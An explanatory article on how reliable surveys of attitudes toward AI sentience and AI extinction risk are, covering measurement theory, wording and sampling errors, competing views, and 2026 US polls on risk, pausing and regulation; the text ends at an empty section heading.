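# How reliable are surveys of attitudes toward AI minds and AI risk?

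## What the surveys ask and how measurement goes wrong

Surveys of attitudes toward AI minds and AI risk ask people whether AI systems can think or feel, whether they deserve moral concern, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) found that US government strategy documents on AI frequently cite survey results, and that public surveys influence the plans of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers can check an election poll against the election result, but they have no comparable check for a belief about what a chatbot feels or a forecast of human extinction. The case for trusting these surveys therefore depends almost entirely on how researchers wrote the questions and found the respondents.

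### Three kinds of survey

In public polls on AI risk, a cross-section of a country answers a few short questions. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov showed 1,128 US adult citizens a list of dangers and asked them to pick up to three that they thought were "the most likely to cause human extinction." YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 55% picked nuclear war and 34% picked climate change. A person who picks AI from such a list ranks it against other dangers but doesn't give a probability.

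Studies of mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities to another being, use longer questionnaires. The best-known series is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, a US research group, has run among US adults since 2021. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports its first three waves. One question reads "Do you think any robots/AIs that currently exist … are sentient?", with the answers yes, no and not sure. The same page defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences. For other questions, respondents use sliders from 0 to 100 to rate, for example, how far AIs think analytically or have feelings.

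Surveys of AI researchers ask for forecasts. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among people who publish at leading AI conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asks how many years until respondents expect a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. A later question asks them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst labeled "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

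### Constructs, reliability and validity

A construct is the thing a question is meant to measure, such as the belief that an AI can feel. Researchers never see the construct itself, only answers. Classical test theory, which *Cronbach’s alpha in mathematics education research* summarises, splits each observed score x into a true score t and an error e:

x = t + e

A survey measure is reliable to the extent that it gives the same answer when the opinion it measures hasn't changed. Someone whose settled opinion would put the feelings of AIs at 30 on a 100-point slider may mark 38 on Monday and 25 on Thursday because of mood, haste or where her thumb landed. Formally, reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores, so a reliability of 0.5 means that half of the variance in the answers is noise.

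Adding questions about the same construct lets some of that noise cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain. If one question has reliability ρ₁, the total of n such questions has reliability

ρₙ = nρ₁ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ₁)

Much of the public debate about AI minds and AI risk relies on single-item measures, in which one question stands for a whole construct. If one question has a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives four comparable questions a combined reliability of (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, so noise falls from half of the variation to a fifth.

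Textbooks usually derive the Spearman–Brown formula for parallel items, which are interchangeable questions with equal precision, but real questionnaires seldom have such items. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024) proved in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* that the formula holds far more widely for long tests, provided that the questions are drawn at random from a large pool and their errors do not correlate. Their simulations show that it can overestimate the reliability of short tests that mix several constructs. The four AIMS sliders cover analytical thinking, rationality, emotions and feelings. Respondents scored AIs nearly twice as high on analytical thinking as on feelings, so researchers should not treat the four sliders as repeated measurements of one belief.

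Psychologists also disagree about whether single questions are as unreliable as the formula implies. Zhang and Colvin (2024) report in *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment* that most researchers consider a single question very unreliable. A minority argue that people given several near-identical questions stop reading and infer each answer from the last, which produces correlated errors that averaging does not remove. Researchers can estimate a single question's reliability from its correlation with a longer scale of the same construct. If the correlation is 0.6 and the scale's reliability is 0.8, the question's reliability is about 0.6² / 0.8 = 0.45. This estimate is too low if the question and the scale measure slightly different things. Repeating the question is a poor alternative for opinions about AI, because a different answer may reflect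 either random error or a real change of opinion.

Unreliable measures also hide relationships. If ρ is the true correlation between two constructs, and r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the survey will show on average

r = ρ × √(r₁ × r₂)

Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Suppose belief in AI sentience and support for AI rights truly correlate at 0.5, and a researcher measures the belief with one question of reliability 0.5 and the support with a scale of reliability 0.8. The observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.32. The shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, drops from 25% to 10%, and the researcher may well conclude that beliefs about AI minds hardly matter for views on AI rights.

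Running the formula backwards corrects for it. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* prescribes this as a sensitivity check for an international survey built on single questions, but the correction needs reliabilities that generally can't be estimated from that survey's own data. The correction is also erratic when measures are noisy. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, corrected estimates of a true correlation of 0.80 ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

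Validity is the extent to which a question measures what it is supposed to measure. A question can be reliable without being valid. For example, people may give the same answer about extinction every month but mean only that they dislike AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. We can't tell from these percentages whether many people believe extinction is likely and feel powerless about it, or whether they tick "likely" because doing so has no consequences, in which case the question measures something weaker than a belief.

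Experts may misunderstand survey questions too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 ESPAI, which asked researchers how much less AI progress there would have been with half of some input, such as computing power. Far more people than expected answered exactly 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

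### Errors that come from the questionnaire

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by how a question or its answer options are phrased. In 2023, 55.7% of one AIMS sample agreed that robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect. In a parallel sample, 71.1% agreed when the statement said "sentient robots/AIs", a difference of 15 points. Adding "sentient" changes the subject of the question, so respondents were not being inconsistent, but a headline that omits the word would misreport their answers.

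An order effect occurs when earlier questions or text in a survey change people's answers to later questions. ESPAI may contain one. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task (HLMI), and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation (full automation of labour). The 50% date for full automation was about 70 years later. Before answering, the second group had estimated dates for four particular occupations, from truck driver to AI researcher, and had named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues list these earlier questions among several possible causes of the gap. The usual precaution is to randomise the order of questions, as Pew Research Center (2025) did with its blocks on the benefits and risks of AI. Earlier questions can still influence each person's answers, but randomising balances that influence across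 the sample and lets analysts measure it.

Measurement invariance means that a scale works the same way in different groups, targets or years, so that scores can be compared. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the other respondents. They either held a different opinion or read "every task" differently, and only a test of invariance could show which. The risk that people read questions differently grows when a survey spans cultures. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on public surveys about AI and found Western knowledge and values built into the questions. Eleven of the papers had no author from the countries under study.

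### Errors that come from who answers

A probability sample is drawn at random from a list that covers the population. Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026) describes one in its methods note, which reports a sample of 1,001 registered voters randomly selected from a national voter file. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for pay. AIMS recruits through commercial panels such as Ipsos iSay, Dynata and Disqo, fills its sample to match the census on age, gender, race, income and education, and then weights the answers to close the remaining gaps. Weighting corrects only for the traits it includes. If people who enjoy online surveys are also more likely to believe a chatbot has a mind, a sample that matches the census perfectly will still overstate how common that belief is. The label "representative" gives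 little assurance against this bias. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers, and the 14 that claimed representative samples used the term inconsistently.

Even with a perfect list of people to invite, a survey can suffer from nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who decline to take part differ in opinion from those who do. The size of the bias is the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference in opinion between the two groups. In the first ESPAI, in 2016, 21% of the invited researchers replied. If the share worried about extinction had been 10 points higher among them than among the 79% who did not reply, the survey would have overstated the share worried across the field by 7.9 points. To discourage self-selection, the organisers kept the topic out of the invitation. They also compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents on demographic traits.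 *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) rules out a large bias from those traits, but not a bias from opinions about AI, which nobody had measured among the non-respondents.

Attrition is the loss of respondents partway through a survey or between its waves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 87 reached the final third of the survey. Answers from that part come only from people patient or interested enough to continue. The loss between waves can be small. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania reinterviewed 1,241 of its 1,330 panel members (93%) about four months later.

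### What a margin of error covers

Press reports usually attach one number to a poll's uncertainty, the margin of error. In September 2026 the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults how great a risk advanced AI poses to humanity's survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the margin as 2.2 percentage points. The figure follows from the sample size n and the share p who gave an answer:

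margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when p is one half. With n = 2,064, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,064) = 0.0216, or 2.2 points. If pollsters repeatedly drew random samples of this size from the same population, about 95% of the results would fall within 2.2 points of the result they would get by asking everyone the same question in the same way.

The 2.2-point margin covers only sampling error, the chance variation in who entered the sample. It does not account for wording, question order, nonresponse, attrition or misunderstood questions. In AIMS, the word "sentient" produced a 15-point gap, about seven times this margin. An opt-in panel is not a random sample, so even the 2.2 points depend on the assumption that it behaves like one.

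Weighting widens the margin of error because some people's answers count for more than others'. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance. Annenberg reports a design effect of 1.67 for 1,320 adults, which makes its sample about as precise as 790 unweighted interviews. Its margin is 3.48 points, compared with 2.7 under the simple formula, which ignores weighting. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US policy group, gives a margin of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters recruited over web panels, compared with 3.1 under the simple formula. The Public First margin equals the simple formula's result, so it apparently makes no allowance for weighting. A poll may therefore report a smaller margin than another only because its calculation leaves out weighting.

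Larger samples do not reduce the other errors. Suppose a question's wording inflates reported worry by 5 points. The typical total error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error. For 2,064 people, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the total is √(25 + 1.21), or about 5.1 points. Interviewing four times as many people reduces it to 5.0.

### Levels, trends and group comparisons

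A level is a single share or average, such as "one in five adults believes that some AI is sentient". A trend is the difference between two levels over time, and a group comparison is the difference between two levels at the same time. Bias does its full damage to a level. In a difference, part or all of it may cancel. If the true shares are p₁ and p₂, and the survey adds a bias b₁ to one and b₂ to the other, then

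observed difference = (p₂ − p₁) + (b₂ − b₁)

If a question inflates reported worry by 10 points in both years of a comparison, both levels are wrong but the trend is correct. This is why researchers repeat a questionnaire word for word. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues list tracking change as one of the survey's purposes.

ESPAI offers a test of the idea, since its two ways of asking about HLMI produce very different forecasts. In 2023, researchers who named a year for each given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI about 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each given year put it 34 years away. Both dates were nearer than the 37 years of the 2022 survey, which averaged the two formats. Forecasts on the question about occupations also moved earlier between the two surveys, but by a much larger amount. The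 50% date for that question moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years, from 2060 to 2047.

Comparing surveys across years cancels out a bias only if the bias stays the same. It can change if respondents come to understand the same words differently. Average ratings of AIs' capacity for emotion in AIMS rose from 34.3 to 36.8 between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT was released in between, so respondents in the two years may have pictured different machines. There is some evidence against that explanation, because respondents in a separate 2023 sample rated language models lower, at 32.7, so thinking more about chatbots should have lowered the average. Changes in recruitment, question order or who agrees to respond can also produce a trend when attitudes have not changed.

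Group comparisons have the same weakness. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among US liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The 19-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the change would be about 8 points if each poll included 300 liberals. A general change in how Americans understand the question would probably have affected conservatives' answers too. But the question may have become partisan, with liberals now using it partly to express distrust of the AI industry or the government.

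Careless answering causes a different kind of error, one that varies with the true share of believers and with how many respondents are careless. Suppose that 10% of the public truly believes some AI is sentient, and that a fifth of respondents click yes or no at random. The survey will show 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%. If the true share later doubles to 20%, the survey will show 26%, so a rise of 10 points will look like a rise of 8. The distortion is worse when groups differ in how carefully they answer. If 10% of older respondents and 30% of younger ones click at random, and 10% of each group truly believes, the survey will show 14% among the old and 22% among the young, a generation gap caused entirely by inattention. AIMS removes people who fail an attention check, and AIPI weights its respondents by whether they passed one.

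A survey question that nearly everyone answers the same way cannot show much change in opinion or difference between groups. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% of US adults said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. That share can rise by at most nine points, however strongly opinion hardens, and two groups near 91% may still differ greatly in how much they would give up to get those guardrails.

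## Three views of how far the results can be trusted

Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter in surveys on AI. On the robustness view, the main findings can be trusted because people give similar answers across question variants, pollsters and years. On the construction view, most people have no settled opinion on such unfamiliar topics and form one from whatever the questionnaire brings to mind. On the measurement view, a percentage means little until researchers have shown which belief their question measures.

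### The robustness view

Katja Grace, who has led every ESPAI survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Her team learned early on that seemingly minor changes of wording shift AI researchers' forecasts, so it kept the different versions in later surveys and randomly assigned respondents to them. In 2023 it used four versions of a question about outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the typical answers were similar. Grace argues that if one phrase had produced the result, the result should have disappeared when the phrase changed.

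The team also repeats its questions almost word for word. One presents the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over research and so speeds up its own improvement, and asks how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was in the 41–60% band in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They also tested wording, and found that adding research on bias to the examples of "AI safety research" made no significant difference to how highly respondents wanted society to prioritise it.

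Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and concedes that experts differ too widely for most of them to be accurate. But she thinks the survey's results disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Whether the median risk is 3% or 8% hardly matters for that purpose. She adds that governments have to guess at a technology's harms when they decide whether to regulate it.

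The AIMS team uses similar safeguards when it surveys the public. Anthis and colleagues left the names of companies and AI systems out of the main survey so that its questions would still make sense to laypeople years or decades later. They also reversed some statements, for example by asking about both support for and opposition to regulation that slows AI development. This helps reveal people who agree with almost any statement, because they will agree with both versions. To keep the survey short, however, the team did not systematically vary its wordings. AIMS is therefore a better test of whether answers change over time than of whether they change with the wording.

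Agreement between pollsters is also evidence that their results are reliable, provided they make different mistakes. If they all rely on opt-in panels, they may all be wrong in the same direction. They can also agree about a country but disagree about a minority within it. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys described as nationally representative. One found a smoking rate of 1% among Bangladeshi women and another found 6%, but the surveys showed no such discrepancy for the European majority.

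### The construction view

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 ESPAI after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), he objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every AI researcher believes. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

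The assumption can make a large difference. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that HLMI will ever exist and, if it does, a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Told to assume that HLMI will exist, she answers 10%. If only HLMI could cause such an outcome, her overall forecast is 0.4 × 10% = 4%, so a headline that gives her answer without the assumption overstates her forecast by a factor of 2.5.

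This part of Dietterich's objection applies to only one of the four extinction questions. The other three concern "future AI advances" or people's inability to control future systems, and don't ask respondents to assume HLMI. His broader complaint applies to all four, because merely asking about extinction suggests it is a serious possibility. Grace replied in the same article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

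Political scientists have long studied why a questionnaire might have this much influence. In 1964 Philip Converse argued that large parts of the public have no meaningful opinion even on issues that politicians have fought over for years, and that when an interviewer asks, these people politely choose an option almost at random. Researchers call the missing opinions non-attitudes. Converse's critics, among them the political scientist Christopher Achen, replied that people do have stable attitudes and that vague questions add error to their answers. Their account follows the classical model, which treats each answer as a true score plus noise.

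Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both accounts. They proposed that most people hold "considerations", or reasons for favouring each side, on most issues. A question brings some of these to mind, partly by chance, though recent thoughts are more likely to be recalled. People then answer by averaging whatever they recall. One teacher in the study strongly favoured more government spending because schools needed money. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

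The theory accounts for both unstable answers and order effects. When interviewers asked the same Americans the same political question six months apart, only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents said the United States should admit communist reporters. The share rose to 73% among those who were first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters.

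On this theory, a poll can give the same result year after year while individuals keep changing their answers. Suppose that 60% of each person's considerations suggest that AI threatens humanity, and that everyone answers from the first one they recall. Every poll will then show about 60% of the public worried, but only about 52% of people (0.6² + 0.4²) will give the same answer in two polls. Repeated polls of fresh samples therefore can't establish that individuals have settled opinions, and researchers need to reinterview the same people. The 60% still reflects the balance of considerations in the public, but it can change without any lasting change of attitude if recent news makes one kind of consideration easier to recall.

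Zaller and Feldman studied questions such as job guarantees and aid to Black Americans, not AI. They expected answers to be steadier on issues close to everyday life, which suggests that opinions about machine feelings should be relatively unsteady. AI researchers know far more about the subject than the public, but expertise may not fully protect them from the effects of how questions are asked. Zaller and Feldman cite earlier work that found such effects among all types of respondents. Grace and colleagues accept that large framing effects count against the accuracy of their aggregate forecasts.

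Zaller and Feldman's theory predicted that people would answer more reliably after interviewers asked them to stop and think about an issue, but this prediction failed. Among the least informed, the correlation between answers given a month apart to the job-guarantee question was 0.45 with this prompt and 0.68 without it. The groups aren't fully comparable, because only the group without the prompt had an explicit "no interest" option, which removed many people with weak opinions. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that making laypeople reflect on AI minds will by itself produce better answers. Zaller later acknowledged that his model also overlooks some attitudes that political elites find hard to shape.

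Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share the distrust of numerical answers, but their argument is about forecasting and doesn't depend on non-attitudes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they call these estimates speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), defending probabilities partly because they let others track who forecasts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to collect forecasts about the next few years, but it doesn't apply to forecasts of human extinction, because no one can build a track record on them.

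### The measurement view

The case for putting measurement first comes from psychology in general. In *Measurement Schmeasurement*, Flake and Fried (2020) use examples such as depression, emotion and personality, and do not discuss AI surveys. They define questionable measurement practices as researchers' decisions that raise doubts about whether a measure is valid, and so about a study's conclusions. In *Next Generation Methodological Reform*, Flake stresses that these practices are a lack of information, not evidence of fraud.

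Flake and Fried want researchers to answer six questions:

1. What is the construct?
2. Why did they choose this measure of it?
3. What exactly did respondents see?
4. How did the researchers turn answers into scores?
5. Did they change an existing scale, and why?
6. Did they invent the measure for this study?

The fourth question matters because researchers have much freedom in scoring. Each item in a ten-item questionnaire can be included in the total or left out, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible sums. Researchers who try several and report the best one may find an effect that isn't there. Researchers also often invent their own measures. Flake and Fried cite a review of Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. In that review, 34 of the 43 multi-item scales appeared to be ad hoc, with no supporting evidence of validity.

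They also warn against the jingle fallacy, assuming that two scales measure the same thing because they have the same name, and the jangle fallacy, assuming that they measure different things because their names differ. The choice of scale can determine a result. Depending on the scales used, the correlation between loneliness and extraversion ranged from −0.44 to −0.19, so the two traits shared between 4% and 19% of their variance. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters* describes a trial of whole-body heating for depression in which patients improved more than the placebo group on only one of four depression scales.

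The same problem is easy to find in surveys about AI. Respondents may mean different things by "sentient", "conscious" and "has feelings", but a journalist can report all three as belief in AI minds. ESPAI asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, and Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether respondents who gave a scenario a high rating thought it likely, disastrous or both. Three of the extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the reported risk is literal extinction, though it sees some evidence that the share is low.

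A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how such ambiguity can affect a headline figure. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the institute's expert panel on AI, the institute corrected its report after criticism for presenting 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. Experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would later say that a rapid-progress scenario best matched events. These are different quantities. If every expert were sure that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and 77% another one, the average answer would be 23%, yet nobody would expect most of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

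Tahaei and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI surveys. They found no feedback from participants at the design stage in 38 of the 44 papers they reviewed. ESPAI does better, since its team asked test respondents to explain aloud how they understood the questions. This can reveal misunderstandings, but it can't show that people's answers reflect a belief they would act on.

Flake and Fried prescribe no single standard of validity. They call transparency a necessary first step, because readers can't judge a measure that researchers haven't described. Applied more strictly than they ask, the measurement view could justify ignoring every survey on AI for years, while governments make decisions anyway.

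### Where the views part

On all three views, wording can change answers, but the views differ on what a change means. ESPAI collects forecasts in two logically equivalent formats, one with the probability fixed and the other with the year fixed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 the two formats produced different forecasts on every prediction question, and that the team averaged them because it had no clear guidance on which was more accurate. Averaging makes sense if each format gives a distorted reading of one underlying belief, but if respondents formed a new belief in response to each format, the average may be a forecast that nobody held.

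The table shows what each view predicts on the six disputed points. The last two columns extend arguments by Converse, Zaller and Feldman, and Flake and Fried, who were not writing about AI surveys.

| Point in dispute | Robustness view | Construction view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Percentages move, but the main conclusion survives. | Small changes move answers a lot, most of all among people with mixed feelings. | Different wordings often capture different constructs, so their percentages are not rival estimates of one opinion. |
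| Probability format | Experts report a substantial risk in any reasonable format. | Estimates follow the format and any example odds that respondents see. | Nobody can compare the numbers without knowing what respondents mean by them. |
| Single items | In a large sample, one question shows the rough level and the trend. | Totals stay steady while many individuals change their answers. | One question mixes several beliefs and agrees only loosely with a good scale. |
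| Scale quality | Different scales lead to the same broad conclusions. | Items on a scale agree partly because earlier ones influence later ones. | Scales with similar names disagree, and some work differently across groups or years. |
| Order | Changing the order leaves the main results in place. | Earlier questions and introductions pull answers toward the ideas they raise. | Earlier text can change what respondents take a question to mean. |
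| Who answers | Careful recruitment keeps bias too small to overturn the main findings. | Results depend on how many respondents had thought about AI before the survey. | Even a perfect sample doesn't make groups comparable if they understand the questions differently. |

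## How far poll wording decides how much AI risk the public reports

In September 2026, five US polls asked about the dangers or the pace of AI, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly calling for slower development. In the first, which Public First ran for Politico, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll announced that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

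The other three polls covered the subject less directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll on how serious the risks of AI are. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC (AP-NORC).

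| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September (The Express Tribune) | 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? (paraphrase) | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? (paraphrase) | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
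| YouGov, 18–21 September | US adults | How serious are the risks of AI? (paraphrase) | "Very serious": Democrats 53%, Independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September (Ortutay and Sanders) | 2,140 adults from a probability panel | How fast is AI developing? (paraphrase) | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

### How answers become headlines

Pollsters who offer graded answers choose which ones to add up for the headline. From the Politico poll, a journalist could report that 17% of Americans think destruction almost certain, that 37% see at least a significant risk, or that 63% see at least a moderate one. For the Quinnipiac poll, the headline could be 38% or 73%. The published headlines, 63% and 73%, differ by 10 points. Counting only the stronger answers would give 37% and 38%, so the milder answers account for 9 of those points. The close match may be luck, because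 the questions differ in several ways.

Politico's answer options mix likelihood with size. "Almost certain" is a probability, but a "moderate" risk could be a one-in-three chance or a 2% chance that someone finds uncomfortably high. Quinnipiac asked about concern over systems that could potentially threaten survival, a weaker claim than saying they could destroy humanity. People may also be somewhat concerned about something they think will probably never happen.

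People's concern about a risk can differ greatly from how likely they think it is. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. For AI the two measures nearly matched, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% at least somewhat concerned. But 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to do so, while only 42% were concerned about it. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people use it to report how worried they are given the odds, and others to report how bad the outcome would be if it happened.

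The option to say "not sure" also matters. YouGov's standard question asks how concerned people are about AI possibly causing "the end of the human race on Earth". When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults this in April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, 40% were not, and 13% took neither side, compared with only 2% in Quinnipiac's poll. Leaving out the 13% would raise YouGov's concerned share to 46 / 86, or 53%. The remaining 20-point gap with Quinnipiac's 73% must come from other differences in wording, differences between the samples, or three years of news.

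The Politico and Quinnipiac polls came out two weeks apart, so timing can explain little of the gap between them. Timing may explain more of the rise since early summer, when Jain reported that 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely. In September 37% saw at least a significant risk, but "likely" is a stricter word than "significant", and Jain's poll covered only registered voters. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The result barely changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. This is evidence against a general shift in mood, although people could have become more afraid for humanity without expecting AI to harm their own daily lives.

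Questions about the pace of AI show a different pattern. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February poll, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody was left undecided. If opinion was the same in both months, most people who would have been unsure in Pew's poll chose "about right" (up 8 points) or "too slow" (up 6) in AP-NORC's, and hardly any chose "too fast" (up 1).

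Pew and AP-NORC found nearly the same share of people saying AI was moving too fast. But those people outnumbered the people who gave one of the other two opinions by three to one in Pew's poll, and by less than two to one in AP-NORC's. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying too fast in early May, so the share ranged from 63% to 71% across the three pollsters, a narrow range for polls on AI.

### Pausing, slowing and regulating AI

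Support for a pause in AI development varies more. In early April 2023, YouGov found 69% support after telling respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months and citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Some critics objected that the question presented only one side, so a few days later YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 people to one of three versions. Support was 61% with the original wording, 57% with a bare question about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 60% with a version that added critics' argument that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research.

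YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. With about 333 people per version and support near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 333) ≈ 0.074

or 7.4 points. A true effect of 4 or 5 points could easily have escaped notice. To get the margin down to 4 points, YouGov would have needed about 1,150 people for each version.

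An unplanned comparison between YouGov's two polls showed a larger gap than any between the three versions of the question. The original wording drew 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second, a bigger difference than chance would readily explain. The first poll came shortly after the letter, when it was fresh in the news. It also covered all adults, while the second covered citizens, and different questions came before the one on a pause. Results can therefore vary more between polls with identical wording than between differently worded questions in the same poll, and gaps between pollsters will often have causes other than phrasing.

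Other organisations have worded questions about a pause differently. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used a more neutral wording in 2023 and found 51% in favour. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about an immediate pause until developers prove safety. In September 2026 Public First asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits. Quinnipiac gave people four options on pace.

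| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April 2023 | Six-month pause, after text on the open letter | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | Six-month pause, no arguments | 57% support, 22% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Pause, more neutral wording | 51% support |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
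| Politico/Public First, September 2026 (The Express Tribune) | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Politico's 48% and Quinnipiac's 30% may well describe the same public. If everyone who told Quinnipiac "stop" would also choose Politico's pause, the other 18 points would have to come from the 47% who wanted to slow down, or about two in five of them. Politico's question didn't offer slower development as an answer, so people who wanted it had to pick the nearest option. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Anyone who cites the 48% as support for a halt is probably counting many people who would prefer a slowdown.

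Results also change when a poll asks people to choose between goals. In another Quinnipiac question, reported in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% chose innovation. AP-NORC let people rate each goal separately. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Measured support for innovation was therefore 14% when people had to choose and about half when they could support both goals. The forced choice is a better guide to what people would give up, while the separate ratings are a better guide to what they would like to have.

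General questions about regulation draw large majorities that shrink once the question names a particular rule or rule-maker. In spring 2026 YouGov (2026) found that 75% of citizens wanted AI to be much or somewhat more regulated, and 4% wanted less regulation. When asked about the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, which was being debated at the time, 31% were in favour, 40% were against and 30% were not sure, compared with 11% who were unsure about regulation in general. Gallup found 97% agreeing that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, a figure a legislator could cite for almost any bill. Just over half wanted the government to write the rules, and about as many wanted companies to develop a shared set.

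### Questions written by advocates

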